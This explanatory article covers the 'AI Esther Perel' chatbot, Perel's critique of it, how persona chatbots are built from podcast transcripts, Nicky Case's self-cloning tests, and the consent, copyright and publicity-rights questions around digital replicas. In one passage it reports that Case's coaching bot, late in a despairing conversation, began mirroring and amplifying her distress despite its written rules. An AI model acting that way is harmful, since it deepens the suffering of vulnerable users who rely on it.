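# The "AI Esther Perel" chatbot and Perel's response to it

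## How a listener built a chatbot from Perel's podcast

AI Esther is a chatbot that imitates the psychotherapist Esther Perel. It is a digital replica, a computer-made imitation of a particular person's voice, likeness or way of speaking. A man built it from Perel's podcast after a breakup, without her involvement, and used it to help him understand relationships. Perel heard about it from a friend and described it in a public talk in March 2023, saying she felt partly flattered and partly plagiarised.

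Perel, a Belgian-American, runs a therapy practice in New York City and consults for large companies. Her two main books are *Mating in Captivity: Unlocking Erotic Intelligence* and *The State of Affairs: Rethinking Infidelity*. In the first, according to a summary by the newsletter platform Substack, she argues that the security and predictability that nurture love can also erode desire. Since 2017, according to the business podcast Masters of Scale, she has also hosted "Where Should We Begin?", a podcast of real therapy sessions. According to the podcast's standard notice, which also opens her 2026 episode *My AI Loves Me Better Than Anyone Ever Could*, none of the guests are her ongoing patients and each episode is a one-time counselling session. The guests are anonymous, and the sessions are edited. Perel told the author Brené Brown, who interviewed her for the podcast *Unlocking Us*,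 that she wanted listeners to be a fly on the wall and to feel less alone. The podcast also gives anyone who wants to imitate Perel many hours of people talking about their troubles and Perel answering them.

### What is known of the bot

Perel (2023), in *Esther Perel on The Other Ai*, told the story of the chatbot at South by Southwest, a technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas. *The perils of the other 'AI'*, from Women's Agenda, reports that a friend messaged her about a man who, after breaking up with his girlfriend, made an "AI Esther Perel" trained on her podcast to help him through the breakup.

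The man, whom Women's Agenda does not name, was Alex Furmansky, a technology entrepreneur. On 19 January 2023, about two months before Perel's talk, he published a post in his newsletter, *Magnetic Growth*, titled "Instead of simply speaking with a therapist, I created an ai one." The title mentions neither Perel nor a podcast, so the post's connection to AI Esther is an inference, though a likely one. Furmansky describes himself as a founder who has sold or otherwise cashed out of two companies and now invests, advises and builds.

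The account of what the bot did for its creator comes from Perel, who said he had reported that AI Esther was better than she was. She added that it was knowledgeable, always available, and could not be distracted by anything from an earlier session. It is unclear which of these reasons were his and which were hers. Women's Agenda doesn't mention him ever having a session with Perel, so he may have been comparing the bot with a voice he knew only from recordings. His opinion of his own bot, relayed by the person it imitates, is weak evidence that it helped him, though it does show that he preferred the imitation.

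On method there is only the phrase "trained on" her podcast. People use those words loosely, for several techniques that copy different things.

### From recordings to text

All of the techniques need the podcast as text. Talk to The Game's *The Origins of this Chatbot* describes what that takes for a bot that imitates Alex Hormozi, who gives business advice on the podcast *The Game*. Its maker had listened to every episode and wanted to argue over half-formed ideas with Hormozi, but could not phone him. The maker is a designer with 25 years of experience and, by the same account, "not a coder".

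The maker's program first read the podcast's RSS feed, the public file that apps use to find new episodes, and downloaded the audio. Deepgram, a commercial transcription service, transcribed the recordings in batches. The maker stored each episode's details with the transcripts and built a small dashboard to keep track of them. Finally, the maker added a chat window and connected it to OpenAI's models, which wrote the replies.

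The maker built the bot over the first cup of coffee each morning for a week, and the result was full of bugs. Attempts to put it online failed so often that the maker started again with a stripped-down version, and the feed and the transcription still needed repairs. Almost none of the reported problems concerned how well the bot imitated Hormozi. The maker reports no test of whether it answers as Hormozi would, and describes it as a personal project unaffiliated with him.

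Someone repeating the exercise today might skip the transcription, since Perel's website links to transcripts, as on the page for her *Trevor Noah Aftershow*. But the text of a therapy session, unlike that of a monologue, has to mark who is speaking. Otherwise the guests' complaints run together with Perel's replies, and the bot may imitate the guests.

### How the text becomes a persona

The replies come from a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue text. The Pudding (2021) illustrated the idea in an essay by an OpenAI employee who had taken an unresolved love to GPT-3, one of the company's early models. Given the words "Hello my name", the model will usually suggest "is". A chatbot's answer is the same operation many times over. The model estimates P(next word | all the words so far), the program picks a likely word and adds it to the text,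 and the model estimates again. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are often fragments of words.)

So a builder who wants the model to sound like Perel can do two things: change the words so far, or change the estimates.

The easiest way to change the text a model responds to is a persona instruction, which the program places ahead of the conversation and the user never sees. It might tell the model to answer as Esther Perel, to ask before advising and to keep replies short. The journalist Jason Fagone explained to Apple News that a small "seed text" sets the style, and the model's earlier training on billions of web pages and books supplies the rest. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* recounts that Fagone had written about a grieving man who talked with a simulation of his dead girlfriend on Project December, a site that the programmer Jason Rohrer had connected to GPT-3.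 Perel is much easier to simulate than a private person because her talks and interviews are widely available online. A general model has probably already learned a good deal from them, so an instruction alone might produce a passable imitation without any material from the podcast.

Retrieval also changes the text the model is given. The program looks up relevant passages in a store of transcripts and gives them to the model along with the user's question. A practical reason to do this in early 2023 was that OpenAI's main text models could take in only about 3,000 words at a time. An hour of talk is roughly 9,000 words, so even one full episode would not fit.

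Fine-tuning changes the model's probability estimates. The builder trains the model further on chosen texts, here perhaps thousands of pairs in which a guest's remark is the input and Perel's reply is the output to match. After enough pairs, the model is more likely to produce replies like hers, without looking up a passage.

Builders often describe their methods vaguely. *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, May 2023) reported that the influencer Caryn Marjorie and a team of developers had "combined" 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos with GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. An example closer to Perel's field appears in a post on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software. The writer's partner coaches people through heartbreak, and the writer gave all the partner's writings and recordings to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT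 that a user sets up with instructions and files.

### A breakup question, from typing to reply

Suppose the bot uses a persona instruction and retrieval, and a man types, "She left three weeks ago and I keep rereading our messages. Should I write to her?"

Before he opened the chat, the program had cut the transcripts into passages of a few hundred words and turned each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The program now turns his question into an embedding too and scores every passage against it, commonly by cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding p, the score is q·p / (|q||p|), which is near 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The program keeps the few passages with the highest scores. One might come from a session with a guest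 who still checks on a former partner every night, and another from an exchange about grief after a separation.

The program then combines the persona instruction, the chosen passages, the conversation so far and his question into one long text. The model continues this text word by word. The reply might be, "When you reread them, what are you looking for?"

The reply may feel like Perel to the man. Its habit of answering a question with a question came from the instruction or the passages, and its fluent English came from the model's general training. The bot's only information about him, his girlfriend and how the relationship ended came from the two sentences he typed.

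With the persona instruction alone, the bot would answer the same question from Perel's public themes, such as the pull between security and freedom, perhaps in sentences she never spoke. Retrieval adds her actual phrases and cases, but the passages can mislead. A question about rereading messages may match a session about a husband who found his wife's texts to a lover, because the words overlap, and the bot then applies advice about an affair to a breakup that didn't involve one. Fine-tuning is best at copying her rhythm and manner, including the length of her sentences and the way she turns a remark back on the speaker. But it reproduces facts poorly, and neither the builder nor the user can trace a reply to a session.

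### How close the copy comes

Nicky Case, a game developer and writer, tried a harder version of the task in 2025, testing whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, could imitate her well enough to fool her friends. She published the results on her blog.

For the first attempt, Case gave Claude a few pages of information about herself. Friends sent open-ended questions, such as what she would tell the person she was ten years ago, and Case and the clone each wrote an answer. The friends received both answers in random order, guessed which was hers and said how confident they were. They were right every time, but on a few questions they were only 60 per cent sure, where 50 would be a pure guess.

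In Case's second experiment, Claude could search a folder of files about her. To write a text message to a friend about films, it picked out her notes on favourite media, personality and relationships, and looked up that summer's releases on the web. Case thought the result was about 75 per cent her style but close to how she would think. She then watched one of the films it had predicted she would like, and gave the film three out of five. This was a single case, as she notes, but it is useful because it separates sounding like a person from predicting what they will think.

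The third experiment dealt only with style. Claude wrote something as Case, she criticised it (one note was "tone down the snark"), and Claude tried again. She roughly estimated that the likeness rose from 60 to 90 per cent in a few rounds, with only samples and a prompt. An acquaintance of hers had done the more laborious work of fine-tuning a model on years of emails, but the model could then no longer say what 2 + 2 was. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model had before.

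Case could correct her clone because she was the person it copied. A listener who copies Perel from recordings can correct the copy only against his memory of her voice, and if he is also in distress, he may well steer it towards the Perel he would like to hear. Case also proposed a stricter test, removing the clone's information about a period and asking it to predict what the person did then. A builder could run a similar test with Perel's podcast by holding back one episode, giving the bot the guest's opening words and comparing its reply with what Perel actually said.

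Case had also set up a coaching bot with written rules on how to treat her, but in a long, despairing conversation it began to mirror and amplify her pain. She explains that anxious text makes the model more likely to produce more anxious text, and that the instructions at the top count for less as the conversation grows. She now ends each message with a reminder to apply the rules. A man who types to a simulated therapist late into the night after a breakup is having the same kind of long, despairing conversation.

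### What a transcript leaves out

Perel says that strangers recognise her by her voice. A transcript omits it, along with her pace, her laugh and the length of her pauses, which are all part of a therapist's work. Perel told Brown that "the listener creates the speaker", meaning that the quality of attention shapes what a person will disclose. Her example was the small "Mm" that changes what the other person wants to say next, a sound that transcription software often deletes as filler. She also described standing beside someone who weeps and saying almost nothing. A transcript doesn't capture that moment, so a model that learns from text has no example of it to imitate.

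Editing removes more, since listeners hear only the stretches that the producers kept. Those are likely to be the ones where something happened, so a bot built from them may get to the revealing question much faster than Perel does in her office.

The podcast's format leaves a larger gap. Guests come for a single session rather than ongoing therapy, so nearly every episode is a first meeting. A chatbot user can return every evening, but the episodes contain very little of what a therapist does in later sessions, such as remembering what a client said a month ago, noticing that the story has changed, or admitting that her first idea was wrong.

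The ordinary episodes also rarely reveal how the guests fared, so the model has no way to favor suggestions that helped a couple over ones they dropped within a week. Perel records follow-up conversations with some guests months later, but she makes those available only to paying subscribers.

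## What Perel said about being simulated

Perel used the story of AI Esther as the opening example in an hour-long talk at South by Southwest in March 2023. According to SXSW's *Esther Perel — The Other A.I* (2024), the festival's podcast release of the talk, she wanted to know how predictive technologies, which suggest what to buy and whom to date, were affecting people's expectations of one another.

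Perel felt flattered and plagiarised, and Women's Agenda quotes her as being "deeply concerned about the clinical and ethical implications". She said she was mostly fascinated.

She also said she hadn't imagined immortality would come "in the form of a machine". Unlike her books and recordings, which will also outlast her, a chatbot will answer any question in something like her manner, including questions nobody asked her while she was alive, and she won't be able to disown its answers after her death.

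Perel then asked whether AI Esther was better than she was, and listed its undivided attention, knowledge and constant availability as advantages. She called it "pure" and said she was often forgetful.

The bot's availability is real, but its memory is more doubtful, given how little text the models of early 2023 could take in. Unless the builder had stored the earlier chats, the bot would not have remembered them the next evening. Perel learned her trade over 40 years through the same sessions that might distract her.

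Therapists often react to such bots more predictably than Perel did. A teacher who gives talks on the subject, writing for Harvard's Department of the History of Science (2026), describes three common reactions. Some therapists applaud because everyone who needs therapy will finally get it, some complacently insist that no machine can replace them, and some passively mourn in advance. Perel's opening doesn't fit any of these very well. She conceded that the copy might be better than her in several ways, then argued about what it would do to its users.

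### Artificial intimacy before the chatbots

The title of the talk called artificial intimacy "the other AI". Perel applied the term to how people relate to each other, rather than to closeness with a chatbot. Giddy, a health website that also reported on the talk, quotes her as saying that people "supposedly are with each other but are not present". She had grown more concerned about this over the previous decade, most of which came before ChatGPT. One of her examples was a man who spent more time trying to crack his dating app's algorithm than he spent on dates.

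Perel explained artificial intimacy more fully in her 2024 conversation with Brown, recorded at the same festival. She said it consists of "pseudo experiences" that should feel like something real but don't. In her example, one person confides something deeply personal and the other answers "uh-huh". The speaker should feel close to the listener but instead feels lonely, and Perel considers this different from the loneliness of being alone. She also spoke of having a thousand virtual friends and nobody to feed the cat.

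Perel compared the experience to ambiguous loss, a term Pauline Boss coined for grief that can't resolve because it is unclear whether the other person is there. The person may be physically present but psychologically absent, like a husband with Alzheimer's disease who is no longer the man his wife knew, or physically absent but constantly on the family's mind, like a deployed soldier. A partner distracted by a phone is like the husband, because they are in the room but their attention is elsewhere.

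AI Esther is an awkward fit. It responded to everything the man typed but couldn't be physically present with him, so it is closer to the soldier, except that the soldier is a real person and nobody was behind the bot's replies. Perel's broader wording, about experiences that should feel real but don't, could also cover a chatbot. Whether it covers this one depends on how the conversations felt to the man, and according to Perel, he was pleased with them.

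Other people soon attached the phrase to chatbots. SXSW's recap described her talk as an exploration of connections with AI for companionship and emotional support, although it quoted her on "disrupted connections" that people had come to accept as normal. In August 2023, the Center for Humane Technology's page for a podcast interview with her, *Esther Perel on Artificial Intimacy* (2023), mentioned chatbot therapists alongside dating apps. That November, the MIT professor Sherry Turkle gave a lecture about chatbots that act as therapists, companions and lovers. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle (2023) used the phrase for the simulated relationship itself.

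Perel went on using "artificial intimacy" mainly in the older sense. When Jeffers, in *Surveillance Is Not Intimacy*, asked for her reaction to artificial intelligence in 2024, she answered that her concern was artificial intimacy and that AI, "on the other hand", was doing a tremendous amount in medicine and mental health. She added that AI was also causing "massive social atrophy" as people lived with less and less contact. The two senses need separate evidence, since a study of couples who look at their phones over dinner is of little use for understanding a man who types to a simulated therapist.

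### The right words

Perel's first complaint was about the quality of AI Esther's answers. According to Women's Agenda, they impressed her because they had all the right words and kept to the right script, but she found them generic.

This is a clinical judgement, the kind a supervisor makes about a trainee who responds correctly to a type of problem but overlooks the individual client. Few people are better qualified than Perel to judge an imitation of her, but she also has an interest in the verdict. Neither report of the talk includes any of the answers she had in mind.

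A researcher could test the judgement, though, by having ten people each send the bot a question about a different breakup, then shuffling the replies and asking judges to match them to the questions. The researcher would first have to delete any details a reply repeats from its question, because a bot can appear attentive just by repeating them. Guessing gives one correct match on average, so judges who do no better have found the replies generic. Perel's own replies to the same ten people should go through the same test, since some of hers might be interchangeable too.

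Even if the bot fails, a generic answer can help, and Perel's podcast depends on this. According to a producer's note on her website, the recorded sessions are meant to support both the guests and everyone who learns from their stories. A listener who has just lost his girlfriend hears Perel respond to somebody else's marriage. AI Esther at least responded to his own question, so the bot did better than the podcast if tailoring is what matters.

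Perel could answer that the listener benefits from having to work out for himself which parts apply to him, whereas the bot's reply already seems to be about him. That is plausible, but she would need evidence for it. She has also said that she wants people to carry her around with them, which the man did more literally by using the bot. In the Los Angeles Times' *Esther Perel on how to find eroticism* (2024), she said that if audiences could "internalize me and take me with you", she would have done something meaningful.

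### A therapist without a body

"Intimacy is embodied," Perel told the audience. "AI Esther is not." She said they had all known intimacy through touch, smell, sight and sound for a year and a half before they spoke their first word.

The first sentence works as a definition. If intimacy requires bodies, a text chatbot can't provide it, and no experiment could show otherwise. But we can't learn from a definition whether the man felt better or understood his breakup, which were presumably his reasons for building the chatbot.

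Perel supports the definition with an empirical claim about how infants depend on contact. During the 2023 talk she showed a film of the Still Face Experiment by the developmental psychologist Ed Tronick, and she described it again to Brown the following year. In the experiment, a mother plays with her baby, then, as instructed, lets her face go blank and stops responding. The baby smiles and reaches out to win her back, and within about 30 seconds loses all composure. When the mother responds again, the baby recovers.

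The mother stays in the room throughout, so the film shows what happens when someone is physically present but stops responding. This is good support for Perel's worry about parents and partners who are looking at a phone, but much weaker support for her point about AI Esther, which had no body and was responding to an adult.

Perel also works with people remotely. She does one-off phone sessions of 45 to 60 minutes for the podcast, and she has praised technology for letting her reach villages on every continent. A phone call still carries breath and hesitation, so she could fairly call it partly embodied. The pandemic is a harder case for her, because she lectured to a green dot on a screen and imagined people laughing. In Katie Couric Media's *Esther Perel Says to Beware of AI*, an interview about her 2024 tour, she called the experience numbing and disembodied but allowed that "you could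 have a connection" that way. So by her own account, people can connect without physical presence, even when they can't have intimacy in her sense. A man trying to make sense of a breakup may have wanted only that connection from a therapist.

Turkle argues that chatbots offer "pretend empathy" because they have not lived a human life and feel none of the loss a user describes. A warm voice or a robot body would not change that. Her claim is about what the bot is, and she accepts that people still find comfort in such programs.

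### Choices that carry grief

Midway through the talk, Perel described several relationship dilemmas and said none had an easy yes-or-no answer. She said that people must live with the consequences of whatever they decide, and that "every choice carries grief for the choices we didn't make." In her view, screens offer a false promise of choosing without that grief. Giddy quotes her as saying that much of what is hard in life consists of "paradoxes that we manage" rather than problems to solve.

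Perel's view that choices like leaving a marriage bring grief comes from four decades of listening to people make them. It is too strong as a claim about everyone, since some people leave a bad marriage and report only relief. If Perel replied that these people had grief they didn't feel, no finding could count against her view. The claim that a chatbot hides what people lose by making a choice is easier to check, because anyone can read its replies.

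A man deciding whether to write to his former girlfriend risks another refusal if he writes and never learning her answer if he doesn't. A language model can describe both risks as readily as a therapist can. Perel objected to reducing complex issues "to zeros and ones", but computers also store her podcast that way, and that doesn't make her advice binary. She was more careful when she told Brown that the world of machines differed from the world of relationships in this respect "at least for now".

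In Psychotherapy Networker's *The Esther Perel Phenomenon* (2024), an account of her stage show in Washington, Perel tells the audience that she has no tips, only invitations, and that she sounds confident but is sure of nothing. When people ask her how to know whether they have found "the one", she asks how she should know. A faithful copy of Perel ought to be just as doubtful, and a bot that learned from her could decline to answer in much the same words.

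The chatbot would have more trouble providing the company that Perel thinks grief needs. She told Brown about a retreat where a woman was going through something alone, and Perel had the whole group of about 120 people sing to her that the burden was too big to carry by herself. Perel said the singing could not remove the sorrow, but a community could make it worth bearing. Researchers could test whether company does this better than a screen. The story is a stronger argument for friends than for therapists, though, because a therapist also leaves when the session ends.

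### A listener who is always there

Perel worried most about how the bot would affect its users' interactions with other people. She pointed out that humans "are not automatically available to soothe you." She compared the bot to junk food, which was quick and always available, built a huge market, and had consequences that people are only now recognising.

Perel predicts that getting used to a listener who is never busy or hurt will lead a person to expect the same from a partner, and to have less patience when the partner falls short. The comparison with food illustrates this sequence but isn't evidence that it occurs.

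She has also described the effect in two contrasting ways, as people asking too much of each other and as people settling for too little. She told the Los Angeles Times that time spent with "algorithmic perfections" gives people warped expectations, so that they demand perfection from others and cope badly with conflict. But *Radical reconnection*, an article by the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson, quotes her as saying in the 2023 talk that digital connections are "lowering our expectations of intimacy between humans". Both could be true of the same person, who might expect a reply within a minute but not mind if it is shallow.

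A study would therefore have to measure the two separately. It could randomly assign people to spend several weeks with or without a chatbot, then record how quickly they expect friends to answer and how much they confide in them. It should also question their friends and partners, because users may not notice that they have become impatient. It could also measure how often people still ask each other for advice. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Love in the Time of A.I. Companions* (2026), Amelia Miller, a fellow at the center, worries about reliance on AI even for small questions, because asking people teaches the skills that closer relationships need.

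Junk food does harm partly by replacing better meals, but most users of an AI Esther would not be giving up sessions with Perel. She takes few new clients, and Lyon (2023), writing in the online magazine UnHerd, reports that hundreds of couples apply for a handful of places on her podcast. Nearly everyone is therefore choosing between the bot and another therapist, a friend, a recording or nothing. Perel's objection is weakest for people who have nothing else, at least until the bot becomes a reason not to look for anyone.

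The man himself is a weaker example. If he was Furmansky, he could probably have paid for a therapist, and the title of his newsletter post suggests that he had considered it. He lacked access to Perel in particular.

The podcast is another problem for the junk-food argument. It too is available at three in the morning and requires nothing of the listener, yet Perel thinks it helps. She could reply that a recording doesn't respond, so nobody comes to expect a partner to behave like one, and that she sends people back to each other. She told the Los Angeles Times that the best therapy sessions continue after they end, for instance in a difficult conversation with someone at home. A chatbot could meet that standard if its user closed the laptop and called a friend. Neither report of the talk mentions whether the man called anyone.

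## Whose consent a copied therapist needs

Perel said AI Esther left her feeling partly plagiarised. Plagiarism usually means presenting someone else's words as your own, but the chatbot did almost the reverse by presenting a program's words as hers. Her complaint makes more sense as one about consent. The man built the bot without her involvement, and her feeling flattered afterwards doesn't amount to permission. Her podcast guests and anyone who confides in the chatbot also have a stake in the matter.

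### What each of them agreed to

Perel hopes listeners will carry her around with them, but a listener who builds a program that answers new questions under her name goes further, and she can't know what it tells him. The law professor Jennifer Rothman argues in *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) that people lose some autonomy when they lose control of their names, likenesses and voices, and that copies can take paid work from them. One man using a bot for his own breakup took little or no paid work from Perel. A public version could take more and damage her reputation. If it told a woman whose husband hits her to be more curious about him, for example, she would remember that as Perel's advice.

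The guests agreed to appear anonymously on a podcast. Whether they agreed to anything more depends on the release they signed, but guests in 2017 are unlikely to have had chatbots in mind. A bot with retrieval can pull up one couple's account of a miscarriage because a stranger typed a similar sentence, then repeat part of it without the rest of the session. If the producers later withdraw the episode at a guest's request, the builder still has his copy. Anonymity does little to stop a sister or a former husband from recognising the story, but they could have recognised it on the podcast too, so the bot mostly adds to a risk the guest had already accepted.

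Rothman uses the term "deceptively-authorized" for fakes that are legal because of a contract or a copyright, although the person shown never knowingly approved that use. Her example is a lawsuit against Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software. Lovo paid two voice actors for recordings and told them they would be used "for research purposes only", then cloned their voices and offered the clones to customers. Rothman is writing about fake recordings, but Perel's guests would be in a similar position if Perel licensed the podcast to a chatbot company, because she can't consent on their behalf.

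The man who made AI Esther knew that no therapist was reading his messages. Subscribers to a public version may know this too, but a therapist's name suggests protections that the bot lacks. Therapists must keep what clients tell them confidential, with narrow exceptions such as a danger to life, and clients can complain to a licensing board. A company that sells a chatbot may store conversations under terms of service that few subscribers read. The conversations could leak, and the company may have nobody responsible for responding to a subscriber in crisis.

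Users also share information about people who haven't consented. A man might paste his former girlfriend's messages into the chat and ask what she meant. People often show such messages to therapists, but a therapist must keep them confidential.

### Who owns the words

The law treats a private text chatbot very differently from a public one. A man might run the private version on his own computer, free of charge, and show it to nobody, while a company might sell subscriptions to the public version under the name "AI Esther Perel". The original AI Esther was closer to the private version.

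Copyright matters most for retrieval and fine-tuning, because both begin with copies of the podcast. In the United States, copyright covers recordings and can also cover the words spoken in them, so a transcript counts as a copy too. Perel or a production company might own the copyright, depending on their contracts.

The builder's main defence would be fair use. Courts consider why he copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much he copied and how the copying affects the market for the original. The man with the private bot copied whole episodes, which counts against him, but he sells nothing and takes no listeners from Perel. The company has a weaker defence, especially if its bot quotes long passages to paying subscribers, because Perel also sells subscriptions.

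A fine-tuned bot that never repeats a passage is a harder case. In early 2026, Rothman called it an open question whether training a model on copyrighted works infringes copyright. She cited an October 2025 ruling by a federal court in California, which let music publishers proceed with claims against Anthropic over song lyrics in its models' training and output but did not decide who was right.

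Copyright doesn't protect ideas or methods. Anyone may tell couples that security can erode desire, or answer a question with another question. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, an interview for the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, Rothman told Popp that a person's "isolated attributes" are no more copyrightable than the person is. A bot that relies only on a persona instruction copies no episodes, so Perel would have little chance of stopping its builder through copyright, however closely the bot resembled her.

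This limit is sensible. Therapists learn partly by imitating other therapists, and if a therapist could own a style of questioning, Perel might have needed her own teachers' permission to use theirs.

### Who owns the name

The right of publicity lets people control certain uses, mainly commercial, of their name, likeness or identity. It would give Perel a better claim than copyright would, at least against the company. No general federal law provides this right, and state laws differ.

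California recognises a right under common law, which courts develop through their decisions. According to Rothman, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant used her identity without her consent, that he did so for his own advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and that she suffered an injury. Comfort after a breakup might count as an advantage. Rothman told Popp that a student who makes mocking videos of a teacher could gain one just by winning followers. But Perel would struggle to show that a bot nobody else saw had injured her. Against the company, she could point to the fees it earned from her name and the licence it never bought. California also has a statute covering uses in products or advertising, which would apply to the company but probably not to the man.

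In New York, where Perel has her practice, the law covers only uses for advertising or trade, so it does not cover the private bot. A company that sells a chatbot under her name would be easy to sue under it. In 2025 a federal court in New York let the actors in the Lovo case proceed with claims under this law over their cloned voices. Rothman describes the decision as one of the first to apply the statute to voice clones.

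If the company dropped Perel's name and sold the same bot as "The Couples Oracle", she would probably lose a lawsuit in New York and have an uncertain case in California. Courts have sometimes protected more than a name or a face. Rothman told Popp about two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* who sued over robots in airport bars that evoked their characters. A district court found that the robots looked nothing like the actors, but an appeals court said a jury should decide. Perel's way of phrasing a question is harder to define than a face, though. Rosenfeld and Chamusco (2026), in *As Digital Replicas Improve, Legal Issues Grow*, note that the right of publicity traditionally assumes a discrete act, such as putting someone's name on a product, and was not designed for a model that synthesises a person's traits.

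Perel could also rely on laws against false endorsement if the company kept her name. Those laws apply only if customers are likely to be confused, so a prominent notice that she had no part in the bot would help the company. The notice would help much less against a right-of-publicity claim, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was fooled.

Protection is less consistent after death. Rothman writes that New York's right against digital replicas of the dead covers only people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. A therapist would probably not qualify, even one with a stage show. California's right covers people whose identities had commercial value when they died. So after Perel's death, a chatbot of her might be easier to sell in New York than in California.

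### The federal bill

Members of Congress have tried to add a national right through the NO FAKES Act, short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. The 2026 bill is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). As Donaldson reported in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, but the House committee had yet to take up its companion bill. On 30 September, the Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked it by himself on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Because the bill has not become law, Perel has only existing laws to rely on.

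The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* wouldn't have helped Perel much against AI Esther. The version that the committee sent to the full Senate defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" of someone's voice or visual likeness. The definition doesn't cover names or ways of writing, so a text chatbot falls outside it even if a company charges for it and calls it Esther Perel. The bill also applies only to conduct after its enactment.

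The company would be liable for offering the public a bot that spoke in a clone of Perel's voice if it knew that she hadn't given permission, or deliberately avoided finding out. The man could still use such a bot alone, because liability requires making the replica, or a product designed to produce it, available to the public. The company would owe at least $25,000 for the product, or Perel's actual losses plus its profits from the bot if that came to more. An individual who released the same bot would owe at least $5,000, even if it was free. A label saying that the voice was artificial or unauthorised would be no defence.

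Supporters argue that people need such a right because state protection is uneven. The bill covers private citizens as well as celebrities, and anyone who finds their voice cloned online could demand the clone's removal without suing first. That might matter more to a podcast guest than to Perel, who can afford lawyers. The Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* adds that the bill is narrow, since it imposes liability for using a replica, not for creating one, and that licences would require written, specific and time-limited consent.

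Rothman thinks a federal law could make matters worse by creating a large market in copies of people who don't really control them. In The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025), she objected that the bill's previous version let an "authorized representative" license someone's replica without that person's knowledge. It also allowed licences of up to ten years, and she doubted that the required "reasonably specific description" of the uses would limit them much. A licence for "audio-visual works", for instance, could cover almost anything. She also warned that replicas made during the licence could stay in use after it ended.

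The 2026 text addresses the first of these objections for living adults by requiring them to sign the licence themselves. It keeps the ten-year limit, the wording about specific uses, and the clause on expired licences. That clause lets people continue using replicas already captured in a recording, image, video or transmission if they follow the original terms. For a chatbot, this seems to cover saved replies but not new ones. If Perel licensed her voice for ten years and then changed her mind, the company would apparently have to stop the bot from talking, but recordings of its old advice could keep circulating.

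Rothman's other main objection is that the bill doesn't address deception when the person imitated has given permission. Perel could approve a voice bot that many callers took for Perel herself, and the bill wouldn't require the company to correct them. This criticism is fair, because the bill's supporters present it as an answer to deepfakes. It's a weaker reason to reject the bill altogether, because Congress could require disclosure in a separate law, and meanwhile the bill would give a remedy to people whose voices are cloned without permission.

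The bill also poses a risk to free speech. Rothman told Popp that a politician might call a genuine recording fake and demand its removal, and that platforms find it easier to take material down than to investigate. The bill exempts satire, commentary and news, penalises knowingly false notices, and lets the person who posted the material contest its removal. Some senators on the committee still doubted that it protected enough legitimate speech, according to Donaldson. A comedian's voice chatbot parodying Perel would probably qualify as satire, but the platform might remove it before anyone decided whether it did.

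### When the expert agrees

Some experts authorise chatbot copies of themselves. The dating coach Matthew Hussey has a paid one, and the couples therapist Figs O'Sullivan built one called Figlet from his own work.

Permission can also improve the copy. An expert who takes part can supply material that a podcast lacks, such as what he tells clients in a tenth session. He can correct replies he would never give, as Case did with her clone. Users have a named person to complain to, and the expert can earn money from the bot and insist on limits before it opens to the public.

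An expert who licenses a chatbot still has to approve sentences he hasn't read. Rothman mentions Speechify, an app that reads texts aloud in the licensed voices of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. The listener chooses the text, so few people will mistake the words for Paltrow's opinions. A relationship chatbot, however, uses the expert's judgement as well as his name. A licence for "relationship advice" would cover a reply to a man who is bored with his marriage and a reply to a woman who is afraid of her husband. An expert might license the first and refuse the second, but then the software would have to distinguish between the two situations.

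O'Sullivan is free to use his own articles and talks, but a therapy session also belongs, ethically, to the clients who spoke in it. Perel ought to ask her podcast guests before authorising a bot built from their sessions. Leaving out the guests' words would protect them better, but to fine-tune the bot, a builder needs the remarks Perel was answering.

An expert's permission may even make users more likely to misplace their trust. A subscriber has good reason to think that an authorised bot reflects the expert's views, but may also assume that it helps people, which doesn't follow. Such trust is riskier with Figlet than with Hussey's chatbot, because a dating coach doesn't have a therapist's professional duties. O'Sullivan's clients can expect confidentiality in his office, and someone typing to Figlet may expect it there too. A therapist who lends his name to a bot should therefore tell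 users, before they type anything personal, who can read the conversation, how long the company keeps it and what happens if they mention suicide.

Rothman lists two California laws from 2025 that address this side of the problem. One covers AI tools in healthcare that imply a human is providing the care and don't disclose that they are AI. The other covers AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. A company that sold an AI Esther in California might have to comply with either law, even if Perel had signed a licence.

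## What a therapy chatbot can and cannot offer

Even if Perel licensed a chatbot and vetted its answers, she wouldn't know whether it helped anyone. She discussed that problem in August 2023, five months after her talk, with Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. They considered whether an AI therapist is better than none. According to the Center's summary, many clients like therapy bots and believe they have had breakthroughs with them, but clients may also lower their expectations to match what the technology can provide, and so settle for less effective care.

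If so, satisfied users, including the man who reportedly preferred AI Esther to Perel, are weak evidence that a chatbot helps. Someone who expects only a quick, kind reply will be pleased to get one. Symptom questionnaires are a better test because they measure how often a person has felt hopeless or slept badly, whatever he thinks of the therapy. Researchers also need a comparison group without a bot, since many people feel better after a few weeks anyway, particularly after a breakup.

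### A couples session with Astrid

In March 2026 Perel released a podcast episode of what she called her first couples session between a man and a chatbot. The man, a data scientist, had partly programmed the AI companion, which he called Astrid, and had been using it for only a few weeks. He had wanted a personal assistant to help him organise his life and move to another country. Astrid began calling him "partner", which he at first took in the business sense.

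Astrid took part through voice messages. The man recorded a message or sent a report of the conversation, and Perel went on talking to him until the reply arrived. She asked twice whether Astrid was hearing them, and both times it was not. In ordinary couples therapy, each partner hears what the other tells the therapist, but here the man largely controlled what Astrid received.

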